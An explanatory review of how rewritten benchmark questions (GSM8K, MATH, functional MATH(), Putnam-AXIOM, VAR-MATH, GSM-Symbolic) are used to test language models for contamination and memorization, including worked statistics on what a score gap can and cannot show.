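# Rewritten benchmark questions as tests of contamination and memorization in language models

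## What benchmark contamination is and what a rewritten question can test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Most widely used benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so the test questions, sometimes with their solutions, can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may score well because it can solve the questions or because it has seen them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

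One way to check for contamination is to rewrite the benchmark's questions. A researcher takes an original item (a question as published in the benchmark), changes its names, numbers or wording to make a variant, works out the variant's correct answer, and tests the model on both. The variant gap is the model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on their variants, in percentage points. A model that has only stored the originals should do badly on the variants. But a model that has stored nothing can also show a gap, and one that has stored a good deal can show almost none, so researchers need to be careful about treating the gap as evidence of memorization.

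### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the studies rewrite questions from one of two mathematics benchmarks. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that human workers wrote for OpenAI. It has 7,473 training questions, which developers may use freely, and 1,319 test questions. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. For example, if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, how many does each person get? The answer is 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them. They also tried to avoid problems that share a template or differ only superficially, so that the test questions would be properly new to a model trained on the rest.

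MATH, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, is harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one easy problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two marbles he can choose. Two yellows make one group and the four colours give six mixed pairs, so the answer is 7. Language models in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, while a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reached 78% on 500 of the test problems, which are now a separate benchmark called MATH-500.

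Researchers usually run these tests with few-shot prompting, chain of thought and greedy decoding. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples before the question. With chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. With greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable next word or word fragment, which removes deliberate randomness from its answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes eight examples with chain of thought and greedy decoding as a common setup. The written steps greatly affect scores. A model that Cobbe and colleagues trained fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they had it output only the final answer. Yet graders usually ignore the steps. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used software that compares the last number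 in the response with the correct answer, so it gives the same credit whether the model remembered the answer or calculated it.

### How test items reach training data

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, define contamination broadly, as any procedure that leaks test data during training so that the data is no longer unseen. The simplest way this happens is that the training data includes verbatim copies of test questions. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the questions in HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming tasks, and found every question at least 43 times. Many problems in the MATH benchmark come from old competitions and were already on a public website when the benchmark was released. Lightman and colleagues then included 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems in PRM800K, a training set that OpenAI released.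 They disclosed this and tested only on the other 500, but a developer who trains on PRM800K without checking for these problems trains on nine tenths of the MATH test set.

Paraphrased test questions are a second route to contamination, and filters that look for matching strings of words mostly miss them. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the GSM8K test questions, trained Llama 2 13B (a mid-sized open model from Meta) on the reworded versions, and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on the test set itself gave 100%, so paraphrases can raise a score nearly as much as exact copies. This is far more exposure than a model would get by accident, so the result is weak evidence of how much real scores are inflated.

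Paraphrases also occur unintentionally. The MATH test set includes a question on how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the MATH training set has the same question worded with "divisible by 11." Yang and colleagues found 79 test items with near-duplicates of this kind. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024), which looked for long runs of identical words instead, reports 228 overlapping test questions. The two methods detect different kinds of overlap, and neither count is complete.

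Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for looser matches that they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that share the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They used the model Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data, and searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found a semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of competition programming problems. Some duplicates are to be expected for exercises as basic as MBPP's, one of which is to flatten a nested list.

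Benchmark questions, often reformatted, can also enter training data when outside testers send them to a model through its developer's servers and the developer later trains on user traffic.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another language model wrote, can also contain test questions. If the model that writes the data has learned questions from a benchmark, it may reproduce them in the next model's training text. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set that an OpenAI model generated. Synthetic data is also common in mathematics. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a set of GSM8K-style problems that GPT-3.5-turbo produced in full, and training on it raised a small model's score on the GSM8K test from 44.6% to 68.2%. That figure doesn't show whether the gain came from useful practice or leaked questions. Matton and colleagues tried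 to distinguish the two with code. When they added a popular synthetic set to one model's training, its HumanEval score rose by 9 points, but its score on 161 newly written problems did not change. They say that test questions may have leaked into the synthetic set, or that short programming exercises may vary so little that a large set covers most of them. The new problems are also harder, which makes the two results more difficult to compare.

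The last route does not require test items in the training data. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on the benchmark is tuning against the test. Some of the chosen version's advantage will be luck with those particular questions. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, running analyses until one comes out significant.

Training on a benchmark's training questions differs from training on its test questions, because the training questions are meant for that use. OpenAI included questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) recommends treating the model's GSM8K score as between few-shot performance and full tuning for the benchmark. Such training does not reveal test questions, but it gives the model practice with questions of the same type.

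### Recalling an answer, recalling a method, working it out

A pair of GSM8K questions that Yang and colleagues noticed shows how much that practice can reveal. In the test question, Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's, and the task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. In the training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30, she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The questions are otherwise the same, even though Cobbe and colleagues took care to avoid such pairs.

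A model can get Emil's question right through answer recall, by recognizing the question and giving the stored answer, 50. It can also use solution-pattern recall, by recognizing the type of question and applying a stored method. For this type, the sum is always 2t + t/2 − 2(t − n), where n is the person's age now and t is the age they will reach. This gives 48 + 12 − 10 = 50 for Emil and 60 + 15 − 28 = 47 for Diane. Or the model can work the problem out without a stored method, building the steps from the relations in the text.

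There is no sharp line between applying a known method and working a problem out. A pupil who has done two hundred age puzzles also applies a known method, and this isn't considered cheating. Yang and colleagues do not settle whether number-swapped training items should count as contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on how many similar questions a model has seen. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by something like muscle memory. The paper reserves "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of text, which is closer to answer recall.

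There is fairly direct evidence that models store test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, restored the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is hard to explain without contamination. It is less certain that Qwen also stored the answers, because in the example printed in the paper, the model completes the question and then writes out a solution.

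Each kind of rewrite interferes with a different part of this.

| Rewrite | Stored answer to the original | Stored solution pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or new names, same numbers | Still correct, if the model recognizes the question | Still fits |
| New numbers | Usually wrong | Still fits |
| Added clause that does not change the answer | Still correct, if the model recognizes the question | Fits, unless the clause prompts an extra step |
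| Added clause or small edit that changes the method | Usually wrong | No longer fits |
| Wholly new question of the same kind | No use | Fits if the type is familiar |

So changing the numbers in a question, the most common rewrite, tests whether a model recalls the answer but barely tests whether it recalls the solution pattern. A model that applies the formula above to every age puzzle will score as well on the new versions as on the originals. Rewording is an even weaker test, since Llama 2 did so well on original questions after training on paraphrases of them.

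### How much of a gap recall should produce

Suppose a model recalls the correct answers to a share m of the original items and solves each of the others with probability s. Its accuracy on the originals is

m + (1 − m)s

and its accuracy on variants, where recall no longer helps, is s. The gap is the difference between them, m(1 − s). Recall only adds to the score on items that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

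If m = 0.20, the model has memorized a fifth of the test. With s = 0.70, accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76% on the originals and 70% on the variants, a gap of six points. With s = 0.97, accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.97 = 97.6% on the originals and 97% on the variants, so the gap shrinks to 0.6 points although the model has memorized just as much. With 1,319 originals and as many variants, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.6 points, so the gap would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

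Strong models are in this position, with high s and unknown m. By June 2024 the best reported scores on GSM8K were above 95%. Zhang and colleagues tested such models on GSM1k, their own set of new questions in the style of GSM8K, and found little or no gap between the two scores. They suggest that either the developers were careful with their data or the models are good enough to solve new problems even after seeing the old ones, and they lean towards the second explanation.

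The formula is crude because it assumes that a model is as likely to recall a hard item as an easy one and counts any recall of solution patterns that survives the rewrite as part of s. The second assumption matters more, because contamination can raise s itself. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on altered copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. After contamination like this, a model could score as well on the variants as on the originals while its benchmark score still overstated what it can do elsewhere.

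### Four sources of a gap

Recall is one of four things that can produce a gap. The others are a difficulty shift, sampling noise, and faulty or ambiguous variants.

A difficulty shift occurs when the rewrite makes the question harder. Larger numbers are a likely cause, since models do worse on otherwise identical problems when the numbers grow. A model with no recall of the originals that solves 76% of them and 70% of slightly harder variants would produce the same scores as the first worked case above. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore kept their new numbers close to the original ranges.

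Sampling noise depends on the number of questions. If a model scores 76% on 100 originals and 70% on 100 variants, the standard error of the difference is about six points, as large as the gap itself. Pairing each variant with its original usually reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

Changing the numbers in a question can easily make it faulty. If Beth's cookies are shared among 15 people instead of 16, each person gets 6.4 cookies. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore set conditions on the numbers, such as divisibility, and recheck by hand any variant that fewer than two models answer correctly. People also make mistakes when they write new questions, and of 2,108 drafts for GSM1k, only 1,419 remained after a second person tried to solve them. Errors in the original questions can also widen the gap between scores on original and rewritten questions, because a model gets credit for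 memorizing a wrong published answer but not for solving the problem correctly.

Image classifiers can also score lower on a new test either because they were tuned to the old one or because the new examples are harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (the effect of years of tuning against the old test), a distribution gap (systematic differences between old and new images) and sampling error, and attributed most of it to slightly harder images. The ranking of models barely changed, better models lost less accuracy, and ImageNet accuracy returned to almost exactly its old level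 when the new test used only the easiest candidate images.

The argument from better models does not apply well to recall. Rearranging the formula above gives accuracy on variants as (original accuracy − m)/(1 − m), a straight line with slope 1/(1 − m), which is greater than 1 whenever m is above zero. If every model had memorized the same share of the test, the ranking would also hold and the better models would also lose less accuracy. The remaining evidence is about how hard the new images were, and a study of rewritten questions needs comparable evidence before it can attribute a drop to memorization or rule memorization out.

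## Turning questions into code: the functional version of MATH

Changing the numbers in a question by hand produces one new question, which can leak into training data as the old one did. Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, instead rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test questions as short programs. Each program, called a functional variant, uses a random seed to generate a new version of its question and the correct answer. They called the collection MATH(), after the brackets that follow a function's name in code.

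They reported that GPT-4 lost 58% of its MATH accuracy when it also had to answer the new versions, and that other models lost up to 80%. Their scoring method is part of the reason these drops are so large.

### Three functions and a seed

Each program has three functions. `inputs` takes a seed, a number that fixes a random number generator's output, and draws the values that vary. `problem` inserts these values into the text of the question, and `solution` calculates the answer from them. Srivastava and colleagues wrote the functions by hand. For each question, they had to decide what could vary, find a general rule for the answer, and set conditions that keep the question sensible.

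One of the original items puts the letters of SIXTEEN in random order and asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other. The seven letters have 7!/2! = 2,520 different arrangements, since swapping the E's changes nothing. Counting the two E's as a single letter gives 6! = 720 arrangements in which they are together. The probability that they are together is 720/2,520 = 2/7, so the answer is 5/7. For any word of n letters with exactly two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n.

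The `inputs` function makes a new word as follows:

1. It sets the random number generator to the seed.
2. It draws a length between 6 and 16 letters, for example 10.
3. It draws the number of letters that come before the two E's, for example 4. The range stops early enough that at least one letter always follows them.
4. It removes E from the alphabet, so that the word cannot contain a third one.
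5. It fills the places before and after the E's with random letters and joins the parts, which might give QKTBEEWMRA.

Then `problem` replaces SIXTEEN with QKTBEEWMRA. `solution` counts the letters, takes 10 − 2 = 8 as the numerator and 10 as the denominator, divides both by their greatest common divisor, and returns 4/5.

GPT-4 answered the original correctly but only one of three new versions. A model that had stored "5/7" could produce this result, but so could one that can apply the method but miscounts the letters in a random string. Language models process text in fragments that are often several letters long, which makes counting letters hard for them, and the letters in SIXTEEN are much easier to count than those in QKTBEEWMRA. The stored answer is also sometimes correct for a new version, because about one new word in eleven has seven letters.

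Srivastava and colleagues made each full set of questions, called a snapshot, by running every program with a seed that combined the name of a month with the text of the original question. They published snapshots for October, November and December 2023, but not the code.

### Functional accuracy and the reasoning gap

A model's static accuracy is its ordinary score on the original questions. Its functional accuracy is the share of items that it gets right in the original version and in all k snapshots. Srivastava and colleagues define the reasoning gap as the relative fall from one to the other:

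reasoning gap = (static accuracy − functional accuracy) / static accuracy

A reasoning gap of 0 is meant to indicate true reasoning, and a gap of 100% full memorization. The variant gap is the difference between two average scores, but the reasoning gap is a percentage of the original score, and a model gets credit for an item only if it answers every version correctly.

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original questions (25.98%) and solved 541 (10.82%) in the original and all three snapshots. Its reasoning gap was therefore (1,299 − 541)/1,299 = 58.35%, the smallest in the study; the largest was 80.31%. The open models, which included Llama 2 70B, solved 1.86% to 12.28% of the original questions and 0.52% to 4.34% in all four versions.

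Of the 541 questions GPT-4 solved in every version, 239 could not vary, because they were already in general form or made sense with only one set of values. Their new versions were the same as the originals. Among the questions that did vary, GPT-4 solved 1,060 originals and 302 of them in every version, a gap of 71.5%. The published figure therefore understates how much GPT-4 lost on questions that changed.

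A different feature of the measure makes the gap larger. Srivastava and colleagues converted only the questions that the models had solved in their original form. This doesn't affect functional accuracy, because a model that fails the original has already failed the item. But it means luck can only count against the model. If a model solves an original by luck and then fails the variants, that counts as a loss, but a model that slips on the original and then solves all three variants gets no credit.

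### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model has memorized nothing and answers each version of a question correctly with probability p, regardless of how it did on the other versions. It might know the method but slip in the arithmetic one time in four, so that p = 0.75. Its static accuracy is p, and its chance of getting the original and all k variants right is p^(k+1). The reasoning gap is then

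(p − p^(k+1)) / p = 1 − p^k

With p = 0.75 and k = 3, the gap is 58%, the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4's static accuracy was 26% rather than 75%, but the argument still holds. A model that solves 35% of the questions three times out of four and never solves the rest would score 26% on the originals and 11% on the functional version, which is also a gap of 58%.

The formula also predicts a larger gap for harder questions, because models solve them less reliably. At p = 0.9 the gap is 27%, and at p = 0.5 it is 88%. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap grows with difficulty and took this to suggest that models rely more on memorization for harder problems. Random errors would produce the same pattern and would also give better models smaller gaps, so GPT-4's having the smallest gap is weak evidence that it memorized less than the others.

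But there is good evidence that random slips don't explain the whole gap. Srivastava and colleagues also calculated the gap with only one or two snapshots. It was close to its final value with one, rose slightly with two and barely changed with three. If GPT-4 had solved each question it could solve three times in four, the gap should have started at 25% and more than doubled with three snapshots. Instead, GPT-4 got the original version of many questions right and failed as soon as the question changed, so its failures were not spread evenly over the versions.

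Memorizing the original questions would produce this pattern, but lucky guesses could produce something like it. A model that always solves 11% of the questions and gets each of the others right one time in six would also score about 26% on the originals and 11% on the functional version, without having memorized anything.

| Number of snapshots | Gap if the model solves some questions three times in four | Gap if the model always solves some questions and guesses the rest |
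|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 48% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 58% | 57% |

The gap in the last column starts fairly high and soon levels off. However, chance can raise the one-snapshot gap to only about 48% for a model with GPT-4's two accuracies, and one in six is a generous success rate for guessing at competition mathematics. So chance probably explains some of GPT-4's gap but not all of it.

Later work has kept all-or-nothing scoring. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics questions in several randomized versions, uses the term "reasoning gap" for the difference between a model's average accuracy across versions and the share of questions it answers correctly in every version. This comparison includes no published original, so it measures the model's inconsistency and cannot detect recall.

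### Harder and faulty variants

The program for an item stays the same from month to month, so if it produces harder questions than the original, it does so in every snapshot, and the gap will be large from the first one. Comparing snapshots therefore cannot rule out added difficulty, rather than memorization, as the cause of the gap. One of the two programs that Srivastava and colleagues print in full does produce harder questions than the original.

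The original question has two spinners. Spinner I has four equal sections with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Spinner II has five with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The task is to find the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. There are 20 equally likely pairs, few enough to check by hand in a minute, and seven qualify, so the answer is 7/20.

The program first draws the number of digits that the product must have, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It gives most of the sections numbers with half as many digits, so a variant can contain five-digit numbers and ask about ten-digit products. Solving such a variant means deciding whether products like 62,418 × 15,907 have ten digits. This one is 992,883,126, which has nine. One number on Spinner I can be anything up to 100,000 in every variant, even when the others have a single digit.

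The program can also add up to five more numbers to Spinner I, although the text still describes "four equal sections." A variant may list nine numbers for four sections, and the program computes its answer as if there were nine sections. GPT-4 solved the original but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three variants, as its instructions told it to do when it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its correct answer to the original had been spurious. They may be right, but "no solution" is also a reasonable reply to a question that contradicts itself.

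They acknowledge that their programs sometimes produce excessively large numbers, but say this is rare. They also list problems with prompting and grading. Their few-shot prompts did not ask for chain of thought, and they expected better prompts to reduce the gap. Models guess and slip more often without written steps, which greatly lowers their scores when scoring is all-or-nothing. GPT-4's static score of 26% also reflects the prompts. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, cite a score of about 88% on MATH for GPT-4 with a much more elaborate method. The grading software also rejected some correct answers, such as "9 choose 2" instead of 36. Such errors widen the gap, because an item enters the calculation only if the software accepted the answer to the original question.

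Some cases do look like recall. One question concerns Euler's polynomial n² − n + 41, which gives primes for many small n, and asks for the smallest positive n at which two consecutive values share a factor greater than 1. The answer is 41. At least one model got this right, but none solved the varied versions. The number 41 is famously associated with this polynomial and appears in the question, so a model could easily produce it without doing any number theory.

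Srivastava and colleagues also found that some models matched published answers that the researchers consider wrong. For √(3x + 6) = x + 2, they say that the benchmark gives only x = 1, although x = −2 is also a solution. The matches disappeared on corrected variants. This hints at memorization, but an algebra mistake could also produce the benchmark's answer, because squaring both sides and then dividing by x + 2 loses the second solution.

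Later papers interpret such drops in different ways. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) attributes the drops on MATH() to some form of contamination. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, treats falling scores on variants with new numbers as a problem of robustness, meaning that the model reasons inconsistently across versions of the same task. Given the spinner program and the prompts, robustness is the safer description because it does not assume a cause.

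### Putnam-AXIOM

Gulati and colleagues applied the method to much harder questions and used more conventional scoring. They collected 522 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, and wrote functional variants for 100 of them. They ran each model five times, each time on a random snapshot and the 100 originals, and compared the average scores. A mistake on one version therefore affects only the score for that version, so the 1 − p^k effect does not arise.

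In one problem, a solver must count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The variant extends the range to 4680 and renames the coordinates. For a range from 0 to N, the published solution adds up to 5N − 2, which gives 10,053 for the original and 23,398 for the variant. The arithmetic is hardly harder, but a model that has memorized the solution can substitute the new number.

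| Model | 100 originals | Variants, average of five snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives o1-preview a drop of 19.6 points, but the results table gives 8 points. The 100 problems are also easier than the full set, on which o1-preview scored 42%, so only the scores on the matching originals make a fair comparison.

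Gulati and colleagues consider the drops for o1-preview, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model statistically significant because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. These intervals come from the five trials, so they reflect how much the scores vary between snapshots, but not how much the scores depend on which 100 problems are in the set. With only 100 problems, the standard error of o1-preview's drop is about seven points before any reduction from pairing, nearly as large as the drop. The drop across most of the models is better evidence than any single figure, although models trained on similar data are likely to fail on the same problems. Gulati and colleagues also say that the small number of variants, 100, limits their statistical power.

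The drop is also hard to interpret because the table combines two types of variant. Only 37 of the variants change a constant. The other 63 change variable names and some of the wording, so a stored answer is still correct. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a more uniform design, with four renamed versions and one deeper rewrite for each of 1,051 Putnam problems.

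Gulati and colleagues also trained a model on the original problems to test the effect of contamination. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants, so the gap grew from 11 to 47 points. Functional variants can therefore detect heavy contamination, but the gap understates its effect on the original score. Training raised that score by 57 points but widened the gap by only 36, because the model also improved on the variants.

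### Functional variants and reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, make fewer careless mistakes than the older models in the MATH() study, so they are a better test of whether the drop is real. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) tested several of them on variants of problems from three high-school contests: the 2023 American Mathematics Competition (AMC) and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

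Their conditions on the numbers are often stricter than those in the spinner program. In one AMC problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the task is to find how far the faster one, Alicia, rides before they meet. The program varies her speed between 10 and 20 but always sets the other cyclist's speed to 30 minus hers, so they still meet after an hour and a half and the arithmetic stays easy.

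Yao and colleagues made up to five variants of each problem and scored them in two ways. The loose score is the average accuracy over the variants, and the strict score counts a problem only if the model solves all of its variants. These are the results for AIME 2025, which has 30 problems:

| Model | Originals | Variants, loose score | Variants, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
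| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.6% | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 81.7% | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |

o4-mini-high drops by 16.7 points with strict scoring but by only 6.4 points, about two problems out of 30, with loose scoring. For all four models, the all-or-nothing rule accounts for well over half of the strict drop. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main measure and use it for the large declines reported in their abstract. The loose score is more useful for studying contamination because both figures being compared are average accuracies.

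The strict scores are still much higher than they would be if errors were independent. If o4-mini-high solved each variant independently with probability 0.87, it would get all five right only about half the time, or slightly more often overall, since some problems have fewer variants. Its actual strict score was 76.7%, so its failures are concentrated in certain problems, as GPT-4's were.

Yao and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination and to the instability of testing each problem only once. The problems' dates give some reason to doubt that contamination matters much for the strongest models. The 2024 problems had been public for a year longer than the 2025 ones, so recall should produce a larger gap on them, but the loose gap was smaller for all four models, at 2.8 to 4.8 points against 6.3 to 6.9 points for 2025. With so few problems, this could depend on which ones happened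 to become harder when the numbers changed. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which reports that frontier models mostly cope with 13 kinds of change to the text of AIME problems, while open reasoning models often do not. Those changes affect how the problem appears on the page but leave its numbers the same.

Contamination is a more plausible explanation for some smaller models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Wu and colleagues found could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their opening words, scored 36.9% on the AMC originals. On the variants, its strict score was 2.0% and its loose score was 22.7%. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the 14-point drop from the originals to the loose score.

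## Changing names and numbers with templates: GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied a similar method to GSM8K to create GSM-Symbolic. The benchmark came out in October 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They turned 100 test questions into templates, generated 50 new versions of each, and tested 25 models. They compared average scores instead of using the MATH() study's all-or-nothing scoring.

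Most models did worse on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested two reasons, contamination and a general inability of language models to reason formally. These explanations predict different results, and the main experiment fits contamination better.

### Building a template

A template is a question with variables in place of its names and numbers. It also needs a domain for each variable (the values it may take), conditions that the values must meet together, and a rule for the answer. The question about Beth's cookies could become this template:

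- Text: {name} bakes {b} batches of {d} dozen cookies and shares them equally among {n} people. How many cookies does each person get?
- Domains: {name} comes from a list of first names, b is 2 to 8, d is 1 to 4, and n is 4 to 30.
- Condition: 12 × b × d is divisible by n.
- Answer: 12 × b × d ÷ n.

A program draws a value for each variable and draws again if the condition fails. If it draws Omar, five batches, three dozen cookies per batch and 16 people, the 180 cookies come to 11.25 each, so the program discards the draw. With 20 people, each gets 9, so the condition holds and these values make the first instance. In a second instance, Lucy might share three batches of four dozen among 18 people, with the answer 8. The original values also meet the condition, with the answer 6.

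One GSM-Symbolic template starts from a question about Sophie, who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The template changes Sophie's name and can turn the nephew into a cousin or a brother. It draws each of the three known counts from 5 to about 100 and the number of balls from 85 to about 200, which allows roughly 100 million combinations.

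This template produces much larger numbers than the original question, although Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to keep the new numbers close to the original ranges. The answer is always at least six times the original answer, and the total averages about 300 toys instead of 62 if every permitted value is equally likely. The question is still easy, but every variant needs slightly harder arithmetic than the original.

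The researchers used software to confirm that no original name or number remained in the templates' text, that the original values met each template's conditions, and that applying the template's rule to them gave the published answer. They also read ten random variants from each template and rechecked the questions that almost every model failed.

Some problems got past these checks. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, produced versions of the 100 templates in 15 languages. They had to write their own program to read the templates, because the Apple team had not provided one. They also fixed several inconsistencies and reworded ambiguous questions. One question asks how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be 25 percentage points or a relative figure.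 If the original question has the same ambiguity, the ambiguity lowers scores on both the original and the variants and need not create a gap between them. But a model that has memorized the expected answer would get the original right and could still misread the variants.

### Fifty versions of the same test

Each of the 50 sets contains one new version of each of the 100 questions, so every model took the same test 50 times with different names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) and four models from OpenAI. All of them received the usual eight solved examples with chain of thought, and all used greedy decoding except o1-mini and o1-preview, for which OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

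Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the gap was about 15 points. Some variation is expected with sets of 100 questions, but Mirzadeh and colleagues find gaps this large surprising because the steps needed to solve each question are the same in every set. They argue that a single GSM8K score is therefore an unreliable measure of a model.

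Models also scored unusually well on the original questions. If a model has never seen the originals and the new versions are equally hard, its score on the originals should be as likely to fall below its average on the 50 new sets as above it. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models, often by more than one standard deviation. Their results table differs slightly, with 22 models scoring higher on the originals than their average on the new sets, 20 of them by more than one standard deviation.

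| Model | 100 originals | Variants, average of 50 sets (standard deviation) | Variant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% (3.6) | 11.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% (3.5) | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% (3.0) | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% (3.4) | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% (2.0) | 3.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% (1.8) | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% (1.9) | 0.1 |
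| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% (2.9) | −0.6 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% (1.6) | −1.5 |

The figures describe only these models, which date from 2023 and 2024. Not all of them did worse on the variants. A chart by Mirzadeh and colleagues shows every model's score dropping, but it compares the variants with the full GSM8K test instead of the 100 matching originals. For example, o1-mini scores 0.6 points lower on the variants than on the full test, but 1.5 points higher than on the matching originals.

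The full table also appears to contain copying errors. It lists seven models in both a base form, trained only to continue text, and an instruct form, trained further to follow instructions. In five of the seven pairs, the two forms have exactly the same average on the variants and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. Even one such match would be unlikely. The identical rows are in both the conference paper and a later version.

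Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, including both forms in these five pairs, and got different scores for each form.

| Model | Published: originals, variants | Rerun: originals, variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, base | 50.0%, 25.6% | 48.0%, 47.7% |
| Gemma 7B, instruct | 33.0%, 25.6% | 31.0%, 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 87.0%, 79.1% | 69.0%, 61.1% |
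| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 87.0%, 79.1% | 86.0%, 82.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 61.0%, 74.6% | 55.0%, 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 74.0%, 74.6% | 77.0%, 69.9% |

The published figures appear to belong to the instruct models. The base version of Gemma 7B did not lose 24 points, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did not gain 14. The rerun is only an approximate check, because the Apple team did not say which model versions it had downloaded, and some other scores also differ from the published ones by several points. Without the base models in the five matching pairs, 18 of the remaining 20 models still scored higher on the original questions.

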